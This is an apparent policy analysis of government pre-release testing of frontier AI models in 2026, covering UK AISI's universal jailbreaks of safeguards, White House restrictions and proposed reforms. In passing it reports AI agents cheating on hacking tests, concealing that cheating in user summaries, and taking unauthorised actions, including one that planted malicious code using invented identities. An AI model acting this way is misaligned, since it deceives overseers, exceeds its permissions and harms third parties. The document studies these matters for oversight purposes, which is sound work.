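| Blocking of hacking requests | No comparison with earlier models in the summary | Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models |
| Users whose requests the system blocks | No option to retry mentioned in the summary | Can easily retry on a less capable model |
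| Share of high-risk hacking examples the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Vetted users with access to more hacking help | Must verify their identity | Individuals must also turn on stronger account security; OpenAI is adding limits for high-risk organisations and countries |
| UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards | Not mentioned in the safeguards section | Several rounds of reported jailbreaks and improvements |

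The tenfold figure compares Sol with previous models, not with the version that the 20 or so partners used, so it does not show that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. OpenAI did write on 9 July that it was taking "a more conservative approach" while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt. The monitoring system's score hardly changed, but it measures only how much dangerous material the system catches, so OpenAI could have started blocking many more borderline requests without affecting the score.

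There is no sign that OpenAI retrained the models themselves. Their scores for refusing dangerous biology requests and resisting planted instructions are identical in the two documents, although OpenAI may have copied the June figures. Another improvement doesn't count because both documents describe it, which means OpenAI made it before the preview began. OpenAI's automated attacks had produced a universal jailbreak that let Sol complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and further work cut this to zero.

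UK AISI's part is much clearer than CAISI's. As in 2025, the British testers had inside access to the safeguards and could see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing. These often took only hours to develop, and some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing attacks. They also appeared to leave the model as capable as before. OpenAI improved the system in response to each set of findings.

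OpenAI did not date these rounds, so some may have taken place before 26 June. Its June document describes its safeguards at length but does not mention the rounds, which suggests that at least some of them came later. If so, the delay gave OpenAI time to act on a government institute's findings before the public could use the model. But the institute was British, and no source says that its findings influenced the White House's request or the release date.

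The repairs were also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had mitigated all the findings of the four private organisations before launch. It wrote only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, and it launched GPT-5.6 even though, by its own account, the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. In June, American officials had reportedly insisted that Anthropic make Fable 5's safeguards impossible to bypass, but they evidently did not hold GPT-5.6 to that standard.

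Some of UK AISI's other findings led to no reported change. In its hacking tests, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. During one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. In separate machine-learning tasks, Sol often described its actions as cheating in its written reasoning but played down or left out the cheating in its summaries for the user. Such behaviour is harder to fix in two weeks than a jailbreak.

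The American review may have led to changes that OpenAI has not described. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government. The review ran through CAISI, and Lutnick, Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took part. Altman's remark is the best evidence that the review affected more than the date and the list of customers, but it does not show whether any change came from a test or from a politician's request. In its account of its safeguards, OpenAI does not credit any change to CAISI. The new limits on high-risk countries fit the administration's worries about foreign access, but OpenAI did not attribute them to the review.

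### Did OpenAI need permission?

OpenAI and Altman described the government's role in different ways. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. In his memo, Altman told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", as quoted by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI told Fortune that it gave officials names and they gave feedback, which could describe either consultation or a veto.

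Accounts of the general release conflict in the same way. Axios' source spoke of a "green light", and Stan and Quartz wrote that the administration had approved the release. The White House denied that OpenAI had needed permission. The press reports are not all independent evidence against that denial. For example, Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, relied on Axios for the statement that the White House had cleared the launch.

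The White House was probably right that OpenAI needed no formal permission, since no source mentions a legal order like the one Anthropic received. But Altman's memo and the report that Lutnick wanted the model "tested and approved" suggest that officials expected to have a say. OpenAI also acted as if it were waiting for the government's answer. It gave no firm date in June, then announced one within hours of the first report that the government was satisfied.

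OpenAI accepted the arrangement as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", but said it should not become the long-term default. The company argued that the process kept its best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems against attack. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

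Representative Lori Trahan, who later sponsored one of the bills to regulate frontier models, objected that appointees were choosing who got the model without any law, process or oversight. The government published no criteria for restricting GPT-5.6 or for lifting the restriction, so outsiders cannot check whether the model passed a test on 7 July or officials decided that the wait had been long enough.

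## What happened when an institute was shut out or stopped publishing?

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first. The exclusion had no known effect on the launch date or the safeguards, but it left the public without an independent account of the model. Three months earlier, the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews. For a few weeks that autumn, UK AISI still published its findings but could not count on early access, and CAISI, which presumably had early access, kept its findings private.

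### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do sensitive hacking and biology work that the public version, Fable 5.1, blocks. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations.

The Financial Times first reported that UK AISI had not received Anthropic's latest Claude model, and that there was concern inside the institute and the British government. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side said whether the institute would get the model later.

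The limit to American customers doesn't fully explain the decision. As Ticong pointed out, the US government had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI could still test it.

In the summer, UK AISI reported an accident in its own hacking tests, in which AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic then paused some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities while it tightened its controls. The pause may have contributed to the decision on Mythos 5.1, though nobody involved has said so.

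### The White House request

A White House request is a more likely reason. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

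The stated reason was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with foreign partners. This is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because the government can use it to repair its own networks first. It is a weaker reason to exclude UK AISI, an allied government's institute that had been testing models jointly with the Americans as recently as July.

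The American official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", a claim that is hard to check. UK AISI had worked on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their general release, which fits such a policy only if American testers had access to each model first.

A rule that the US government tests first could still leave time for UK AISI. If a developer sets aside three weeks for government testing and the American review takes one, UK AISI has two weeks left. If the American review takes all three, UK AISI gets the model only at launch.

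Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and has not publicly confirmed that it withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. But it said in its launch announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones.

Mythos 5.1 is the only well-documented case of the request affecting a launch. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) connected the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had released on 22 September. Kelly asked both companies to confirm this, but neither had replied when the article came out.

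### How Britain regained access

The British government said little in public but lobbied in private. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for it. The Straits Times ran the same news from Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters had received no immediate comment from the White House or the two companies it asked.

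As far as is publicly known, the reversal still stood in early December. American developers may give UK AISI their models before release but don't have to, as was the case before September. Neither account of the reversal mentions whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

### Did the launch look any different?

None of the reports on the exclusion mentions a change to the launch date. Leaving out one tester saves a developer time only if its other tests finish before that tester would have, and Anthropic still had its own tests to complete.

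The safeguards followed the same two-version plan as in June. The model itself seems to have improved. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic warned that the simulations don't predict how the model will behave in real use. At least one kind of behaviour got better without a British test of the new model. But UK AISI may still have contributed, because Anthropic had learned from the institute's accident with Mythos 5 what that model could do outside a simulation.

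The exclusion must have affected the system card. The card for Fable 5 had included UK AISI's finding that the institute could get around some of the safeguards within hours. The launch documents for Mythos 5.1 could not include any such finding by UK AISI because it had not had access to the model.

UK AISI could presumably attack Fable 5.1's safeguards after the launch, as any customer could. But without Mythos 5.1 or another version with fewer protections, it would have had trouble measuring the abilities those safeguards restrict. Attackers could also have exploited any weakness the institute found before Anthropic fixed it.

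### Why one launch cannot settle the question

The request was meant to put American testers first, so if it worked as intended, at least one government had tested Mythos 5.1. The launch therefore shows, at most, what happens when one of two institutes is missing, and the other may have found the same problems that the missing one would have.

The customers were different too. A jailbreak matters most when a model is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are a closer comparison, but Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 after Amazon's report, and Fable 5.1 probably inherited it. The White House was also influencing who could get new models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use them. A narrower launch in September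 could easily have resulted from that policy.

There are also too few cases to detect an effect reliably. Of the three 2026 launches examined earlier that had no direct White House intervention, only GPT-5.5 had a product change that could be linked to a government test. If testing visibly changes a third of launches, comparing one tested launch with one untested launch will miss the effect about two times in three.

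UK AISI could get better evidence by testing Mythos 5.1 late. If it quickly found a serious flaw that Anthropic had missed, and Anthropic then fixed it, that would be a fair indication of what was lost by excluding the institute. If it found nothing new, that would suggest the other tests had been enough for this model.

### The order to stop publishing

The accounts of CAISI's silence are based on an article by Amrith Ramkumar in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. Unnamed sources told Ramkumar that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order of 2 June. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

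The directive reportedly came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern could justify withholding some findings, and UK AISI had withheld its own biology results in 2024. But a blanket pause also covers findings that wouldn't help an attacker, such as whether a developer had fixed a fault.

A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the directive, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The administration has not published the directive, so its exact scope is unknown.

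Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, on 26 June. He supported a larger role for the National Security Agency but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on its work. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports".

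Other information had also become harder to get. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to give a nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, key documents about the unpublished testing framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

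### What CAISI published before and after June

After the directive, the center published assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) and new guidance on testing methods, according to NIST's list of its publications. It had published three reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and May 2026, so its work on them did not slow down. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) was describing the center as having "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad.

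The list has no report devoted to an American model after the directive. The last two such reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, came out in late 2024, about 18 months before anyone reported an order to stop publishing them. The directive therefore cannot explain that gap, though it may have prevented later reports.

Until June, readers could still learn something about American models from the reports on Chinese ones, which used them for comparison.

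| Report | Date | American models | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | The subject of the report | Hacking, biology, software, safeguards |
| o1 | December 2024 | The subject of the report | Hacking, biology, software |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, each with its own scores | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
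| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, each with its own scores | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unnamed in the text, mostly as averages | Hacking |

In its May report, CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 71% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 at 46% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 32%. Anyone could use these scores to compare the two American products, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6.

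UK AISI and CAISI's joint July report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), says that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, and that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. It adds that the two most capable models completed the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those scores were already public for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an informed reader can probably guess which models they were.

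The directive may be why the names are missing, but a simpler explanation for the narrower range of subjects is that the institutes published the assessment a week after Kimi K3 came out. They also wrote that the way the model was hosted had limited which tests they could run.

Khanna also complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese censorship. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English. The DeepSeek report of 1 May 2026 has no section on censorship, so the omission began before the reported directive.

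The July report shows that testing of American models continued. The institutes had run the models with safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

The directive, as reported, covered only CAISI's own reports. If it extended to results that companies wanted to publish, it could also explain why CAISI's findings were missing from the hacking and biology sections of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

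### The evaluations nobody outside has seen

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. By then, it and its predecessor had published five reports on particular models or model families. One report covered several DeepSeek models, so the five covered about seven models. Even if CAISI counted each of those models as a separate evaluation, more than 30 evaluations had no public report.

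Some of these probably had little to do with a launch. The DeepSeek report of May 2026 compared 35 models, and if CAISI counted such comparisons in its total, many of the 40 may have been routine tests of products already on sale. Others may be unpublished because the center is small and writing a report takes staff away from testing. ABC News put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

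If one in ten of the 30 or so unpublished evaluations had led a developer to fix something, there would be about three changes that outsiders might never have heard of. Companies sometimes publicise such fixes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2025, but they have less reason to mention a finding that they rejected or one that made them drop a feature before announcing it.

When the testers publish no report, the public has to rely on the developer's account, as it did for CAISI's opinion of the repaired Fable 5.

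## Does the lack of visible effects show that the testing fails?

The lack of visible effects does not by itself show that the testing fails, because people disagree about what the tests are for. Some critics think that testing without legal power mainly makes launches look approved. Defenders point to repaired safeguards, better-informed governments and more careful preparation by developers, all of which can happen without changing a launch date. There is reasonable evidence for the repairs, some for the effect on governments and very little for the preparation.

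### Do the tests make a launch look approved?

Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships with testing bodies", and saw this as part of a wider attempt to avoid strict American and British rules. A company that has let a government test its model can mention the test whenever a lawmaker asks whether it needs regulating, whatever the testers found, because the company decides how much of the result to publish. The 2024 launch documents fit this criticism, since they named the institutes but gave no findings.

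In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called UK AISI's work "invaluable", but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Earlier, in July, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited UK AISI with world-class technical skill but found it disconnected from regulators who could act on its results, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

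After the institutes jailbroke the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the Center for AI Policy argued that in any other industry such a failure would lead to a recall of the current version and a significant delay to the next.

The British institute answers that it does not approve models. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote as its director and chief technology officer that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the science is "too nascent" for outside testers to certify a system. Testers can show that a model did something dangerous, but if they find nothing, a user may still get it to behave dangerously.

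The comparison with recalls is also weakened because a car fails a safety test when it misses a standard set beforehand, and the institutes had no such standard for Sonnet. UK AISI had begun to work on "capability thresholds", abilities that should trigger a particular response, and hoped to define in advance which results would cross one. Without a threshold, even an alarming result does not establish that a developer should stop. Delaying the models of 2024 would also have prevented little harm, since they were mostly no more capable than those already on sale.

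Both replies are less convincing for 2026. The newer models can attack computer networks by themselves, so it is harder to argue that there was no reason to delay them. And most people hear about a test from the company, without the institute's disclaimer. When Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic publicised CAISI's praise for its safeguards, and the commerce secretary spoke of working to "approve" the model. A customer could reasonably take these statements as a government endorsement.

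The critics have not shown, however, that testing has made anyone complacent. If companies hoped testing would satisfy lawmakers, it did not satisfy the Commons committee, which looked closely at the arrangement and asked for new laws.

### Are launch dates the wrong measure?

Other people judge the testing by the faults it helps fix. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the aim was to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used". Xander Davies of UK AISI told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

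On this view, a successful test will often not change the launch date. Suppose testers get a product four weeks before launch and report a jailbreak in the first week, and the developer blocks it in three days. The launch goes ahead as planned. If the testers had found the same jailbreak the day before launch, fixing it might have delayed the launch by two days. That delay would be a sign that testing had started too late, not that it had worked better.

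By the same argument, a body without legal power could still have an effect. A developer that is shown a real fault has good reason to fix it, because a few days of engineering work is minor compared with a missed launch.

The main weakness is that nearly all the evidence comes from the developers, and others sometimes overstate it. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, defended UK AISI in the think tank's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. She wrote that the institute had found more than a dozen vulnerabilities before GPT-5's release, "all of which were fixed before release". OpenAI had claimed less, and was still patching one jailbreak when it published GPT-5's system card.

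Fixing every flaw that testers find would not make a product safe. If there are ten ways past its safeguards and the testers find four, an attacker needs to find only one of the other six. The product's safety then depends on how hard those six are to find, so the time an expert needs to break in is a better measure than the number of repairs. That time has risen for some systems, though mainly because the companies built stronger protections of their own.

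In November 2026, UK AISI told the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning was about AI safety in general, including human control of AI, so it does not contradict the finding that jailbreaks have become harder. But it suggests that a long list of patched faults would be poor evidence that the next generation of models is safe.

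Easy repairs are also weak evidence of how developers would respond to a finding that called for major steps, such as retraining a model or keeping it from the public. No public case has yet tested whether a company would do either on a government institute's advice.

### Have the findings helped governments act?

UK AISI describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe". According to Ilott and Leung, the tests give governments an "empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". If that is the purpose, a test can succeed even when the company changes nothing, as long as officials learn something in time to use it. For example, if a government learns in March that a model due for release in April can find flaws in hospital software, it has a month to start repairs before criminals can use the model.

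The evidence should then be in what governments did. The clearest example is a warning that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, in a letter on 29 November. The next day he read parts of it to a committee of MPs, including its conclusion that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

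It is less clear that the letter caused these policies. Burnham told the MPs that he had received it only the day before, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He had been talking to the institute and to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the previous few days, so the institute's staff may have influenced him earlier. But Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, wrote that many of the prime minister's principles had already appeared in the committee's report.

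No public evidence links the letter to any particular test before a launch, either. One of its main subjects was AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The institute could have learned about that from its contacts at the companies, without testing any unreleased products.

The evidence that testing affected spending and cyber defence is weaker. The British government's latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not connect the money to a test result. Burnham also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, but this followed an attack on the work and pensions ministry, apparently carried out with the help of AI tools. Earlier findings about new models' hacking abilities would have been a good reason to hold such a review before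 the attack.

UK AISI publicly warned about Claude Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement, soon enough to help people who defend networks. According to CEPA, the institute warned that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The results in Anthropic's system card that very probably came from UK AISI were narrower, since the model failed against simulated industrial equipment. Nobody seems to have reported a specific repair that followed from the warning.

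In the United States, officials reportedly waited for CAISI's tests before they accepted the general release of GPT-5.6. That is close to what Ilott and Leung had in mind, although officials have not disclosed what they learned from the tests. To show the value of its testers, a government could publish a few dated examples, such as a flaw they reported in May and a department that repaired its systems in June. It could wait until the repairs were done, so that the examples would not help an attacker.

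### Would developers prepare less without a test?

UK AISI has also argued that outside tests are "a critical part of incentivising best efforts at improving safety". A developer that expects government experts to attack its safeguards has a reason to try the likely attacks first. If its own staff find and fix some faults, the experts have less to report and the product launches on time.

If developers fix faults before a government test because they expect to be tested, the result looks the same to an outsider as a pointless test of a model that was already good enough. The better this incentive works, the fewer faults testers find and the fewer visible changes follow. This makes the claim that testing improves models in advance hard to disprove, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence other than the test results.

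Some evidence of that kind could exist:

- Internal schedules or messages might show engineers finishing a safeguard because government testers were about to arrive. Former employees could describe the same thing.
- If the safeguards of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI improved unusually fast after they signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, that would support the claim. UK AISI had already tested some Google models, so Microsoft and xAI would make the cleaner comparison.
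- An institute could run an experiment. It would choose some types of misuse at random, tell developers months ahead that it was going to test those, and then test the others as well. If the safeguards were stronger against the announced types, the developers had probably prepared for the test.

The existing data are suggestive at best. Safeguards have been strongest against biological misuse, which the institutes focus on, but the companies also single it out in their own safety policies.

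There is some evidence against a strong effect. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew in 2026 that UK AISI would attack their safeguards, and its testers still found jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within hours. Developers also expect attacks from private testers, paid jailbreak hunters and ordinary users, which gives them much the same reason to prepare. The government's test at most adds to that pressure, and probably adds more where its experts have secret knowledge of weapons or attackers that private testers lack.

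Expecting a test could even do some harm if developers trained their models to refuse the questions they expected and left similar ones unprotected.

### What critics would change

Critics have proposed changes to almost every part of the arrangement. The table lists four of the main proposals and the problems they would address.

| Reform | Weakness it would address |
|---|---|
| A legal right to test, with a minimum window | Access depends on goodwill, and UK AISI had only preliminary results when Fable 5 launched |
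| Published results | Most of CAISI's evaluations have no public report |
| A duty to answer findings | Outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic did about the jailbreaks of 2024, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could check the repair |
| A power to delay a launch | The testers can only persuade, and American officials restricted models in 2026 without published criteria |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the lack of a legal right to test models as one of ten gaps in British law. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) described UK AISI's early access as "a system of patronage", dependent on American companies and perhaps on the American government. In 2024, Ilott and Leung, leaders of the institute, welcomed the government's plan to give it a basis in law as a step towards "the power and independence required" for its work.

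A right of access would be worth little if a company could hand over the model the night before a launch. UK AISI's description of its methods, written in its first year, gives some idea of how long a window would need to be:

1. Quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a report.
2. If these reveal a worrying improvement, testers spend another one to two weeks working with the model by hand and developing new attacks.
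3. The most serious cases need several more weeks of work by outside experts, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human volunteers.

If the AI Security Institute ran these stages one after another, the first two would take 14 to 28 days. The 30-day maximum in the American executive order would then leave two to 16 days for the third stage, which is probably too short for the models that most need that stage. The institute called the scheme a work in progress, and it may work faster now.

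A fixed testing window would delay a minor update as long as a major advance. A law could avoid much of this delay by requiring only the first stage of testing for every model and extending the window if the results were worrying. Jurisdiction is a harder problem for Britain, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside its reach. Britain could require testing before a company sells a model there, but the company could then launch everywhere else first.

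Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to depend less on early access to models. They suggest that it help private testing firms grow, through shared tools and government contracts, and do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents. This would make it less damaging if Anthropic or OpenAI refused to give early access, but it would not replace the institute's work of finding faults before the public can use a model.

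Secrecy makes it hard to judge any claims about testing, and in the United States it covers the rules as well as the results. After a lawsuit, the American government released 132 pages of records about its testing framework in September 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

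Test results often contain sensitive material, which Ilott and Leung rightly gave as a reason for withholding some of them. But an institute could safely publish which model it tested, for how many days, how many serious faults it reported and how many of those the developer had fixed by launch. These facts would have answered many of the questions about the 2024 and 2025 tests.

A duty to answer the testers' findings would require a developer to tell them whether it had fixed each fault, accepted the risk or rejected the finding, and why. The testers would then check the repairs. These checks would partly fill one of the gaps listed by the Commons committee, the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

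The main objection is that formally replying to every finding might divert resources that companies, especially small ones, would do better to spend on safety. Lehane warned that a patchwork of state laws could have this effect. The burden should be manageable for a company like OpenAI, whose engineers already have to reproduce a fault to fix it. Publicly admitting that a fault had not been fixed would also attract attackers, so the developer would have to reply in confidence first.

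The Commons committee also noted the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated British regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The institute had earlier suggested that regulators might be able to block releases that appeared unsafe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

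The power to stop a launch would give developers a reason to act on findings that are expensive to fix, but it could also make the testing worse. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes unprotected models and internal documents that no law required them to share. The companies might share less with testers who could stop a launch. Giving that power to a separate regulator would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the companies would know that the regulator could see the testers' results.

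Politicians could also misuse the power to delay any launch by punishing a company they disliked and calling the reason classified. The events of autumn 2026 make this a serious worry. UK AISI regained access to new models only 17 days after the White House's request to withhold them became public. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported concerns about the independence of the American testing body, whose staff were by then reporting informally to the White House.

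The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to bring in federally funded research centres would partly fix the American system. The centres would assess the models, but security agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get a model early. The federation accepted that another layer of review would take time and money, but thought this manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Agencies could still ignore the centres' assessments, but would find it harder to do so quietly.

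Developers worry most about losing time. Lehane argued that the people who defend computer systems need new models quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers. Delays would also affect only companies under the government's authority, while Chinese developers continued to release models that anyone can download. This is a strong argument against long or open-ended delays, but a much weaker one against a delay of a week or two to repair a known fault, since attackers would also have to wait for the new model.
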